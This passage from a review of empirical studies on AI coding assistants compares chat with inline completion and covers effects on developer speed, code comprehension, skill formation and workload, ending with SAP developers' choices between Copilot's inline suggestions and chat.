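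The buttons may have made up for some of this. Nam and colleagues looked at the last function each participant used before finishing or failing a sub-task. When it was a typed question, professionals succeeded in 32 of 45 cases and students in 18 of 31. When it was the overview or a button, professionals succeeded in 5 of 9 and students in 11 of 13. The numbers are small, and students may have been content with a button on the easier sub-tasks.

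Most participants still preferred typing their own questions. Almost all (97%) rated being able to do so as very or extremely important, and 53% said the same of the overview, even though participants used the overview more than any other function. They often clicked it first, and some buttons appeared only after that, which means its click count probably overstates its value. The three buttons together got about two clicks per person, compared with more than eight typed questions. A menu button may be enough for some tasks, as Sergeyuk and colleagues argued, but understanding unfamiliar code seems to raise questions that designers can't list in advance.

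### How useful it felt

On the TAM questionnaire, participants rated GILT higher than search engines for both perceived usefulness (33.49 vs. 27.3) and ease of use (34.2 vs. 29.75), and both differences were highly significant. On NASA-TLX, they felt less rushed and more successful with GILT, while mental demand, effort and frustration did not differ significantly. The feeling of success matched their measured progress, but the measured times showed no difference corresponding to the feeling of being less rushed.

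The comparison with web search somewhat favored GILT. Participants got a tutorial and three example prompts for GILT but no introduction to web search. Searching also meant leaving the editor, so the study can't separate the benefit of a language model from the benefit of having help next to the code. Participants seem to have valued the combination. Of the 19 who compared GILT with ChatGPT, 17 named an advantage of GILT, and a major one was that it sent their code along with the question.

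### Comprehension outsourcing

Some participants made their changes without reading the program properly. They described the result they wanted, took the model's suggestion and moved on, which one of them called "comprehension outsourcing". Another had not expected to be able to start editing the program without reading all of it or knowing much about it.

Nam and colleagues worry that this habit could harm code quality, though they accept that a 20-minute limit encourages people to finish tasks rather than study code. Outsourcing was fairly safe here because every sub-task produced a picture, so participants could see whether the bunny was upright. It is much riskier when mistakes are hard to see, such as a rounding error in an invoice. The quiz results are consistent with the worry, since people got more done without clearly understanding more.

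### A randomised trial of learning with a chat assistant

Participants in the IBM study had named learning as a benefit of chat. In January 2026 a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn more or less with chat. The 52 participants wrote Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a Python library. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the work on its fellowship programme, but the assistant in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

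Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Participants first wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Then they wrote a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could use web search and a set of written instructions. A random half also had a chat assistant at the side of the screen, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The researchers gave everyone up to 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could.

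Afterwards everybody took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered finding bugs, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. The researchers left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, a significant difference (p = 0.010) of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is substantial for a library that people had first used less than an hour earlier. The difference was widest on the debugging questions.

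The assistant did not save much time. People took about 23 minutes on average with it and about 25 without it, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.391). This probably understates the benefit a little, because four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved a lot of time, but mainly because people without it got stuck on ordinary Python, such as how to format a string. The researchers then gave everyone hints about Python syntax, and the gap in speed shrank.

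Shen and Tamkin think that people without the assistant learned more because they made more mistakes. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Fixing some of these errors can teach programmers concepts that were on the quiz. If a programmer calls Trio's `sleep` function but forgets the word `await`, the pause never happens and Python warns that something was "never awaited". To fix that, the programmer has to find out what `await` does. If an assistant writes the line correctly, the programmer doesn't need to find out. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the number of errors, so they haven't tested it.

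### How people used the assistant

The averages hide very different ways of working. The researchers watched screen recordings of the people with the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
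| Iterative AI debugging | Had the assistant find or check their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

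The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the group without the assistant. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%, so the entire loss came from half of the group with the assistant. Asking conceptual questions took no more time than gradually handing over the work.

The table shouldn't be read as a set of instructions, because nobody assigned people to the patterns. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, and Anthropic warns that the analysis does not show cause and effect. Some of the groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people.

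Participants asked for explanations more often than for code (79 requests against 51), and 21 of the 25 people with recordings asked for at least one explanation. Some spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions, which helps to explain why the group as a whole was not much faster. Pasting the assistant's code or retyping it by hand made no difference to quiz results. This counts against one IBM participant's idea that having to copy code over gives a developer a useful moment to think.

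People partly noticed the trade-off. Those with the assistant found the task easier but reported learning less, and some commented that they had been lazy or still had large gaps in their understanding.

### Does the loss last, and is it worse with more automation?

The Trio quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people remember later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) includes a second retention quiz after 48 hours. The 29 students who used ChatGPT did better on the coding assessment than the 26 who did not (0.89 against 0.69 out of 1), but worse on both retention quizzes. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is different from understanding a program, and a working developer can look the line up, but the result suggests that the gap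 doesn't close by itself.

Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents, which need even less from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page, using either an agent that edited the files or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished more of the game but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They knew that they understood it less well, and preferred the agent anyway. The chatbot could not see students' code and helped only with syntax, so the study compares an agent with something close to writing by hand. Ordinary chat assistants lie somewhere in between.

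### Finding errors in chat-written code

Developers mostly need to understand code to fix or change it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this understanding with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them.

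| | Written alone | Written with chat | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the method | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants understood code they had produced by chatting less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The difference between chat-written code and their own was only just significant (p = 0.043). Searching for errors took about half a minute longer in the chat-written method, which is small next to the ten minutes saved, so on these numbers chat seems worthwhile. But the methods were short, participants had written them in the same session, and the researchers used a fairly modest model that ran on their own hardware. Oertel and colleagues expected larger systems to behave differently, as did several participants.

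How people used the chat mattered here too. Those who pasted in the task description and kept most of the code it returned were slower to find the errors. Ten people admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One stopped when the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self."

### Reading other people's code with newer tools

Two later experiments also tested GILT's original question, whether a language model helps people understand code that somebody else wrote. In the more controlled one, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, half of the time with Google's Gemini open in a browser. They then answered four questions about each program without Gemini. They averaged 3.22 correct answers on programs they had read with Gemini and 3.23 on the others. About half of the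 quizzes had perfect scores, which left little room for improvement, so harder programs might give a different result.

White and colleagues also measured mental effort. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier, and with Gemini the responses were 11.2% slower. Yet the students' NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. GILT's participants had also reported no significant difference in mental demand, and this result suggests that such ratings can miss a real difference. Part of the extra load may come from having the chat on a separate screen, which GILT was designed to avoid.

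Roughly a quarter of the students read Gemini's explanations instead of the code, much as GILT's outsourcers had done. One of them said this took longer and that the explanations left out important information.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave 15 graduate students the more realistic task of adding features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application. With Copilot, including its chat, they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, not a significant difference. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so familiarity with the application should, if anything, have raised their scores with Copilot.

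Ten of the 15 students said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application, and several explained that they had used it only to produce code. After writing or inserting code, the students who understood the application best went back to read the surrounding program 10.8 times on average, against 2.3 times for the others. With 15 people and no random assignment to these habits, the study cannot show whether rereading improved their understanding or whether stronger programmers reread more.

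## Two experiments that compare chat with completion directly

None of the experiments on understanding code gave some people chat and others completion, and the IBM participants who compared Socrates with Copilot did so from memory. Two teams published experiments in 2024 that compared chat and completion directly. The models they used are several generations old, so the exact speed gains no longer mean much, but their observations of how people use each form remain more relevant.

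### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

When developers finish a task sooner with chat than with completion, the chat panel is only one possible cause. If a product runs its chat on a large model and its completion on a small, fast one, the whole gap might come from the models. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, looked for this problem in 325 experiments with coding agents. They separate the model from the harness, the software around it that manages the context, provides tools and runs the agent. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses, 115 included a comparison in which the model changed too, and 35 had no comparison in which only the harness changed.

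Running chat and completion on the same model solves that problem, but the result may hold only for that model. Baltes and Treude cite a test of three models on three harnesses in which switching the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. A careful study would therefore use several models.

Context is harder to equalise because chat and completion differ partly in what they send to the model, so making the two prompts identical would remove part of what researchers want to study. Researchers can still give both forms access to the developer's code, and they can report exactly what each model received, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) recommends for evaluations of coding agents.

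Both forms also need to be tested on the same tasks. The wording of the tasks matters because a detailed specification that participants can paste into a chat panel is a nearly perfect prompt, and developers seldom get one at work. The mix of tasks matters too. Barke and colleagues' participants liked short suggestions when they knew what to write and wanted to ask questions when they didn't, so a study that used only unfamiliar libraries would probably favour chat.

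Finally, participants need equal practice with each tool, and ideally they should not know which one the researchers built. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares a new assistant with Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers ran both on the same Claude model in the same editor and called them Assistant-1 and Assistant-2.

### RealHumanEval: 243 people in a web editor

For *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a browser-based code editor and analysed the work of 243 people who used it. The name refers to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems that AI developers use to test models without human programmers. About 80% of the participants were computer science students, and two thirds of all participants used AI for coding at least once a week.

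Each person had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as possible, one at a time. The researchers gave each of them one kind of help for the whole session:

- **Completion:** dimmed code appeared after a two-second pause in typing, or when the participant pressed a shortcut.
- **Chat:** a panel beside the code answered questions and remembered earlier messages, with a button for copying code.
- **Nothing:** the same editor without an assistant.

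The researchers tested three models in both chat and completion: a small (7b) and a larger (34b) version of Code Llama, Meta's open model for code, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For completion they used the variant of each model that continues text, and for chat the variant trained to converse. The two variants performed similarly on benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, the team added a chat group that used it. No completion group used GPT-4o, and the chat group was not part of the random assignment because the researchers ran it later.

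Neither the chat model nor the completion model received the task description, because the researchers wanted to imitate real work, where the model has no access to what the developer has in mind. The completion model received the code in the editor, but participants had to put anything the chat model needed into a message. They weren't allowed to use Google, Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

Nine of the 17 tasks were short algorithmic exercises. Four asked participants to fill in or change existing code, such as the missing parts of a program that checks passwords. The other four involved data. In some of these, participants saw a table before and after a change and had to work out the rule. In one, the first column changes from 6, 9, 10, 6, 1 to its running total, 6, 15, 25, 31, 32. The second column goes up by one, the third has the fourth added to it, and two rows of zeros appear at the bottom.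 Most programmers could work this out by eye, but they would have to remember how to do each step in pandas, Python's usual library for tables.

People without an assistant took an average of 400 seconds per task. With GPT-3.5, through either chat or completion, they took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04). Code Llama 34b saved 64 seconds and GPT-4o saved 60, but neither difference was significant. People with Code Llama 7b took 10 seconds longer. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many tasks they completed. The average was 3.6, so saving a fifth of the time would have added less than one task per person.

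The assistants seemed to help most with the data tasks, where they cut the time by 26.3%. They cut it by 17.1% on the editing tasks, but people with an assistant took 11.4% longer on the algorithmic exercises. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

People performed about equally well with chat and with completion when both used the same model, but the experiment would usually have missed a real difference of a minute per task. Task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, and most groups had only 25 to 35 people instead of the planned 50.

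Participants nevertheless rated chat as significantly more helpful than completion (p < 0.001). On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 averaged 6.3 in chat and 5.09 across chat and completion combined, so its completions must have scored around 4. Participants who used GPT-4o in chat gave the highest rating, 6.9, but chat clearly scored higher than completion even without them.

Both the chat and the completions were worse than the products people could buy at the time. The researchers gave the completions a random length, so many stopped in the middle of a function. Participants complained about these fragments and found that suggestions came too often. They were between three and ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared by itself. Chat users wanted the assistant to receive their code and latest error automatically. It's hard to say whether these problems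 hurt chat or completion more.

### Did acceptance and copying track performance?

Companies can collect acceptance and copy rates much more cheaply than task times. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that these rates follow how helpful people find an assistant, but not necessarily how much it speeds them up.

Their main evidence comes from Code Llama 34b, which saved people about a minute per task even though they accepted only 5% of its suggestions. They accepted 9% from the 7b model, which saved no time, and 15% from GPT-3.5. In chat, they copied from 27% of the 34b model's messages, 29% of the 7b model's and 35% of GPT-3.5's. Participants' comments partly explain the 34b model's low rates. Many said that its completions lacked context, for example by ignoring the existing code or switching to another programming language. It also took about 10 seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as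 either of the other models.

This evidence is weak. The difference between 5% and 9% could be chance (p = 0.19), as could the differences in copying and the minute that the 34b model saved. GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and saved the most time. The experiment is a plausible example of how acceptance rates can mislead, but three models are too few to tell whether they usually do.

The survival of accepted code looked like a better guide to speed than acceptance did. Accepted code from GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34b was more likely than code from the 7b model to still be in the file unchanged up to a minute later, which matches the measured times. Ziegler and colleagues had found survival almost unrelated to how productive developers felt. Both results could be right if survival is related to speed and acceptance is more closely related to how developers feel.

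### Copilot, a GPT-3 chat panel and a browser

Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, had 24 people each use VS Code under three conditions: with Copilot's completion, with a chat panel that ran on GPT-3, and with no assistant. Participants could search the web in every condition. Nine worked in software development, and the others had learned to code through their studies and personal projects. The researchers excluded five more people for completing no task or for breaking the rules, in some cases by opening ChatGPT in the condition without an assistant.

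The three tasks were to analyse the words on a web page, transform a table of car production data, and add text to a PDF template. Participants had about 15 minutes for each task, which consisted of small steps that built on one another. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of task and tool so that no tool always came first or always got the easiest task. Before each task, participants watched a video about the tool and could code along for as long as they liked.

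Participants implemented about 65% more requirements per minute with either assistant than with the browser alone. The overall difference between the three conditions was only just significant (p = 0.037), and a few participants were unusually fast. One finished the Copilot task in just under four minutes by copying the feature descriptions and letting Copilot write most of the code, apparently without checking it thoroughly. Another took less than three minutes with chat.

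Code quality hardly changed. Everything participants had implemented passed the researchers' tests in 14 cases without an assistant, 12 with completion and 13 with chat. Participants still rated their performance higher with the assistants, which Weber and colleagues read as a sign that they trusted them too much.

Completion and chat produced similar amounts of accepted code, but in pieces of very different sizes. With Copilot completion, people accepted an average of 12.6 snippets of about 43 characters each, roughly a line of code. With chat, they took 5.0 snippets averaging 205 characters, although a few long ones raised that average and the median was 111. Only four people using completion and two using chat took code from the web. Weber and colleagues think that chat mostly replaced search, while completion sped up the typing of code that people already had in mind. This fits Barke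 and colleagues' distinction between exploration and acceleration.

Participants also used each tool for tasks meant for the other. One typed questions to Copilot as comments. Some used the chat for quick single lines of code, then complained that switching to the panel was unnecessary effort.

This experiment compared the tools fairly on tasks and training, and also on context, because participants could easily send selected code to the chat panel. The models were less well matched. They were related, but Copilot's specialised in code. Weber and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the finished code was of similar quality. But finished code includes the participants' own corrections, so its similar quality doesn't mean that the two models made equally good suggestions.

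### Where the results agree and differ

| | Mozannar and colleagues | Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who got what | 243 people, one form of help or none each | 24 people, all three conditions in turn |
| Models | Variants of the same model behind both forms | Copilot's model for completion, GPT-3 for chat |
| What the chat model received | Messages only | Messages and any code that people sent |
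| Web search | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Gain over no assistant | About 20% less time per task with GPT-3.5, none with the weakest model | About 65% more requirements per minute |
| Chat against completion, as measured | About equal | About equal |
| Chat against completion, as rated | Chat more helpful | No significant difference |

Neither team found a difference in speed between chat and completion. Their agreement is some evidence that the two are similar, since the designs have different weaknesses, but both experiments were too small to rule out a moderate difference. In both, people who used completion had more comments in their code than people without an assistant. Many of these comments were probably prompts for the tool, and Weber and colleagues noticed that most only restated the next line of code.

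The two studies differ much more in the gains they found over working without an assistant. Weber and colleagues' participants implemented 65% more requirements per minute, which means they spent about 40% less time on each. That is twice the saving that Mozannar and colleagues measured with GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues did not allow web search, which should have made theirs the larger gain, because their unassisted group had nothing to consult. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Weber and colleagues' participants had clear written steps that they could paste into a prompt, while Mozannar and colleagues chose tasks that no model could solve completely. One of Weber and colleagues' participants remarked that work rarely arrives in a form that one can just copy, and that writing the prompt takes time too.

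The disagreement over ratings probably has several causes. Mozannar and colleagues' chat was the only place where participants could ask a question, so it also served as their search engine. It was compared with completions that broke off at random points, whereas Weber and colleagues' participants had Copilot, a finished product. Weber and colleagues also had only 24 participants, so they could easily have missed a real preference. Two of those participants strongly disliked the chat, rating their satisfaction with it 0 and 29 out of 100.

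Participants in both experiments complained that chat answers were too long, and some of Mozannar and colleagues' participants wanted only code unless they asked for an explanation. Better models have not removed the problem. In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of Copilot, some participants went to the chat panel because inline suggestions came without reasoning, then found the long responses time-consuming to read.

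### Comparisons with newer models

No randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared chat with completion on newer models. Mozannar and colleagues released their editor and data, so others could repeat the comparison fairly easily. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers at SAP chose between chat and inline suggestions themselves. This is closer to real work, but it makes the effect of each form hard to separate from the developers' reasons for choosing it.

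The closest experiment is the tic-tac-toe study by Balepur and colleagues, which randomly assigned students to an editing agent or a restricted chatbot, both running GPT-4.1. Only the agent could read the students' files, so the study did not control for context. The result of the first task isn't enough on its own. When everyone then had to add features to their own game with only the chatbot to help, students who had started with the agent did little better than the rest. They had better code to build on but understood it less well. For new tasks, most students said they would prefer to be able to switch between the two assistants.

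Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub without random assignment. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted completion made about 40% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. The gain was about 140% when they also used interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside them, and 180% when they added agents that work on their own. With all three tools, releases (published versions of the software) rose by only 30%.

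These data have no separate category for ordinary chat. The closest category is interactive agents, which came later than completion, so the developers who used them also had better models. Demirer and colleagues find that the gains grew around major model launches. At least part of the jump from 40% to 140% therefore probably comes from the models, and we can't tell from the data how much would remain if completion and agents had used the same one.

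## SAP developers choosing between inline suggestions and chat

Researchers decided who got chat and who got completion in the two experiments that compared them directly, but developers at work usually have both in the same editor and choose for themselves. In the second quarter of 2025, researchers from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and the software company SAP followed 22 SAP employees in California for four days to see which they chose and how their tasks went.

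*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) reported the first results, which covered time, completion and workload in controlled sessions. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (July 2026) adds participants' ratings, a log of their everyday tasks and advice on choosing between inline suggestions and chat.

### Four days at SAP

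The participants were twenty software developers, a quality specialist and an architect. All knew Java well. On average they had five to ten years of experience and had used generative AI at work for six to twelve months. Each did a controlled session on the first day and another on the last, and worked normally in between.

Each session had six short tasks in random order: writing code, debugging, documenting code, writing unit tests, summarising an email or a recorded meeting, and brainstorming about team-building or better meetings. The programming problems came from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval that covers several programming languages. The researchers used code complexity measures to pick problems of about equal difficulty.

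Half of the participants had no Copilot during the first session's main tasks. In the last session everyone had it and could use inline suggestions, chat or both. Copilot ran on GPT-4o unless a participant switched models, and its chat started in "ask" mode, in which it answers questions. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) also describes an edit mode, in which Copilot proposes changes to files the user has picked, and an agent mode.

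After every task, participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The researchers then reviewed about 66 hours of screen recordings by hand, noting how long each task took, whether the participant finished it, and how many suggestions and chat prompts there were. They excluded one participant from most analyses for not following the instructions.

### What the developers preferred

Before the first session, participants rated statements about AI at work from 1 to 5. They agreed most strongly that it helps with monotonous tasks (4.50) and makes them more productive (4.32). On average they were neutral about whether it makes work more fulfilling (2.91), and ten disagreed. They used AI mostly for writing code, testing and debugging, tasks that took up a little over half of their working week. The most common complaint, from seven people, was inaccurate answers, especially on complex problems.

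After trying Copilot in the study, they rated inline suggestions higher than chat:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Inline suggestions | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| I feel more productive | 4.33 | 3.8 |
| I feel more satisfied | 3.72 | 3.4 |
| It saves me time | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The developers judged the output of inline suggestions and chat to be about equally relevant and easy to understand. The differences are small for a group of this size, and the researchers don't report whether any of them is statistically significant.

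The timing of the questionnaire probably also favoured inline suggestions. Half of the participants answered it after three warm-up tasks that involved only coding, two of which they did with Copilot, so they rated chat before using it in the study for debugging or summarising.

Inline suggestions were also more common than chat, making up more than half of the interactions for 14 of 20 participants. Like acceptance and copy rates, the counts for inline suggestions and chat aren't really comparable, because only inline suggestions appear without being requested. In the recordings, participants used inline suggestions by trial and error and discarded much of the code.

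Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study rated chat higher than inline suggestions, but the suggestions they used were cruder than Copilot's. Most of them were also students, who may have had more questions to ask.

In answers to an open question, participants who had used both preferred inline suggestions for simple coding that needs small changes, and chat for debugging, for work other than coding, and when they wanted an explanation or needed the assistant to consider more of the code. This is close to Barke and colleagues' split between acceleration and exploration.

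### Time, completion and workload

The researchers compared tasks that participants did with inline suggestions only, with chat only, with both, and without Copilot. They used regression models that allow for differences between people, between individual tasks and between the six types of task. The models for time and workload predict logarithms, so the percentages below are conversions of their coefficients:

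| Compared with no Copilot | Inline suggestions only | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | About 37% less | About 36% less | No significant difference |
| Finishing the task | No significant difference | Odds about 3.3 times as high | No significant difference |
| Felt workload (NASA-TLX) | About 45% lower | About 34% lower | No significant difference |

The estimated time savings are probably too large. The model holds the number of suggestions and prompts constant, but tasks without Copilot have none. Tasks with many suggestions and prompts also took longer, so a typical task with Copilot probably saved less than a third of the time.

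The researchers' preliminary check points the same way. They found no significant difference in task time between the two groups of participants, or between the first and last sessions, so they analysed all the tasks together. If Copilot saved a lot of time, some difference should have appeared, because one group did half of its tasks without it. With only about ten people in each group, the check could easily have missed a large saving, but it is the only comparison of times that doesn't depend on what developers chose to do.

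The evidence that chat helped participants finish tasks is limited. Completion differed significantly between chat and no Copilot (p = 0.039), but the form of help as a whole was only a marginal predictor (p = 0.059). Participants could not use inline suggestions to summarise an email or brainstorm, so chat was almost the only form of help used for those two types of task. Everyone finished the brainstorming tasks, which made the statistical model unstable. Some of chat's advantage may come from the summary tasks, and the researchers don't report a significant difference in completion between chat and inline suggestions.

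Copilot's benefit is clearest in perceived workload, though the researchers corrected some of the scores afterwards. One of the six NASA-TLX scales runs in the opposite direction from the others, and some participants noticed this only after several tasks.

The study laptops had German keyboards, which swap the Y and Z keys and require an extra key to type Java's curly brackets. The researchers told participants about the differences and expected no bias, because every task involved typing. However, an awkward keyboard slows typing, which favors any tool that types for the developer, especially inline suggestions.

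### Using both forms in one task

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that developers who used both inline suggestions and chat in the same task gained little. They think switching between them works like a small interruption, since the developer has to shift attention and approach the problem in a new way. They also suggest that developers switch because their first choice did not suit the task.

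The evidence that Copilot saved time is weak. Participants took an estimated 20% or so less time when they used both inline suggestions and chat than when they worked without Copilot, but the data are consistent with anything from roughly 40% less to 10% more. Time did not differ significantly among the three ways of using Copilot. The evidence on workload is stronger, since participants reported a significantly higher workload when they used both than when they used inline suggestions alone (p = 0.006).

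Even so, switching may not have caused the extra load, because nobody told participants when to switch. For example, two developers might get the same debugging task. One asks the chat, gets the right fix and finishes, so the task counts as "chat only". The other gets an explanation that misses the bug, goes back to the file, tries a few inline suggestions and finishes late, so the task counts as "both". In the second case, the wrong answer caused both the delay and the switch. The models can adjust for a task that is hard for everyone or a person who is always slow, but not for one person's bad luck with one task.

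The finding that only moderate use saves time has the same problem. Tasks took less time than the no-Copilot average of 5 minutes 43 seconds when participants used up to 13 inline suggestions or six chat prompts, and mostly took longer beyond that. A developer sending a seventh prompt usually has a problem that the first six did not solve, so these numbers are weak evidence about when to stop prompting. In an interview on the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Developers' experience of working with GenAI* page, Brandebusemeyer herself says that heavy chat use can mean that problems with the code remain.

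Switching could still burden developers, and there is some other evidence that AI users do more of it. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' survey answers with two years of logs from their IDEs. The number of times a developer returned to the IDE window rose by about 6.4 a month among AI users and fell by about 7.6 a month among non-users. In the survey, roughly as many people thought AI had decreased their switching as thought it had increased it. The logs count moves between windows, so they are more relevant to a chatbot in a browser than to a panel in the editor. One developer left the SAP study convinced that managing several windows, tools and tasks at once was a large part of their mental load, and another planned to turn off inline suggestions.

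### The working days in between

Between the sessions, participants recorded each task they worked on using a paper form kept in view on their desks. They rated how much mental effort the task took (1 to 7) and how productive they felt (1 to 6), and noted whether they had used AI and whether it had helped. They could use any AI tool, and the form did not record whether they had used chat or accepted suggestions, so the log covers AI help in general.

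The SAP developers recorded 445 tasks, of which 41.6% were development work such as coding, testing and reviewing. They used AI in 54.6% of the development tasks and in about 8% of the others, such as meetings, messages and administration. They found AI helpful in 88.1% of the development tasks where they used it. Twelve of the 22 developers found it helpful every time, eight sometimes, and one never. They may have used AI more than they normally would, because the researchers had encouraged everyone to use it for at least an hour a day.

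Development tasks took more mental effort with AI than without it (4.72 vs. 4.14, p = 0.008). Participants did not feel significantly more productive with AI (3.93 vs. 3.72, p = 0.275). They did feel more productive when the AI had helped than when it had not (4.00 vs. 3.27, p = 0.043), but that comparison includes only about a dozen development tasks where the AI had not helped.

An earlier analysis of the same log found that developers felt significantly more productive with AI across all their tasks. The results probably differ because developers used AI mostly for development, and people may feel more productive writing code than sitting in meetings. The July 2026 paper's ratings of felt productivity for development, collaboration and other tasks should settle this, but they (4.57, 3.30 and 2.25) are nearly identical to its ratings of mental effort (4.57, 3.30 and 2.23), and 4.57 is well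 above both averages for development tasks. One of the two sets is probably a mistake.

Developers reported a lower workload with Copilot in the controlled sessions, but more mental effort when they used AI at work. The researchers considered whether developers were saving AI for harder tasks, but found this less likely because participants had described using it for routine work. They think the extra effort came from checking the output and switching between tools. Both explanations fit the data, because a developer can use AI for routine unit tests and for a difficult bug, and the form would list both as development tasks with AI.

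*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) also accounted for the type and length of each task. Mental effort was related to both the task and the use of AI, while wristband measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature added little. Type and length are only rough measures of difficulty, so the study only partly fills the gap in the evidence.

White and colleagues found that ratings like these can also miss effort. Students who had read a program with Gemini responded to a buzzing motor 6.9% more slowly even during the quiz, when they could no longer use Gemini.

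### A rule of thumb for choosing

*Beyond Productivity Assessment* ends its comparison with three questions that a developer should ask before starting:

- Is the task mainly about code?
- How much of the codebase does the model need to see?
- Does the output need explaining?

The researchers recommend inline suggestions for coding that needs little context and no explanation, such as boilerplate (standard code that varies little between programs), documentation and tests. They recommend chat for debugging, finding information in a codebase, brainstorming, summaries and complex work in general. They also advise developers to choose one form at the start instead of switching halfway.

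The division of tasks between inline suggestions and chat matches participants' stated preferences, and part of it follows from what the tools can do, since inline suggestions can't summarise a meeting. The measurements don't show that following this division makes developers faster. To test that, the researchers would have to check whether chat helps more with debugging than with boilerplate, and whether the opposite holds for inline suggestions. Their statistical models treat the form of help and the type of task as separate factors, so they can't show whether one form suits a particular type of task.

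The advice against switching between inline suggestions and chat has weaker support, because developers may have switched only after the first form had failed. In that case, staying with it would make things worse. A fair test would randomly assign a form for each task and have some participants switch at a fixed point, whether or not they were stuck.

The rule also depends on products that have since changed. The researchers describe inline suggestions as relying on a few lines around the cursor, but Copilot's now also draw on other open tabs. The tasks were small, familiar problems that GPT-4o had probably seen in training, and current models would solve more of them at the first attempt, through either inline suggestions or chat. The part of the rule about needing an explanation seems most likely to last, because inline suggestions still come without one.

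### Asking the assistant or asking a colleague

The SAP developers agreed that they turn to AI for feedback more quickly than to their teammates (a median of 4 out of 5). Before the study, they disagreed that the AI's feedback is more helpful than their teammates' for solving a problem (2 out of 5), but in questionnaires at the end of each working day, they were undecided (3 out of 5). The difference may reflect more practice with the tools, or only that the daily questionnaires asked about one ordinary day instead of work in general.

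*Generative AI and Developer Workflows*, by Stray, Moe and colleagues, gives some reasons why developers ask ChatGPT before their colleagues, even though it is less helpful. The researchers watched two teams at a Norwegian financial technology company on 25 days between May 2023 and February 2024 and interviewed 14 people. Six interviewees said they considered whether colleagues had time before asking them, which isn't a concern with ChatGPT. One developer would start with ChatGPT when working from home, because people took longer to reach.

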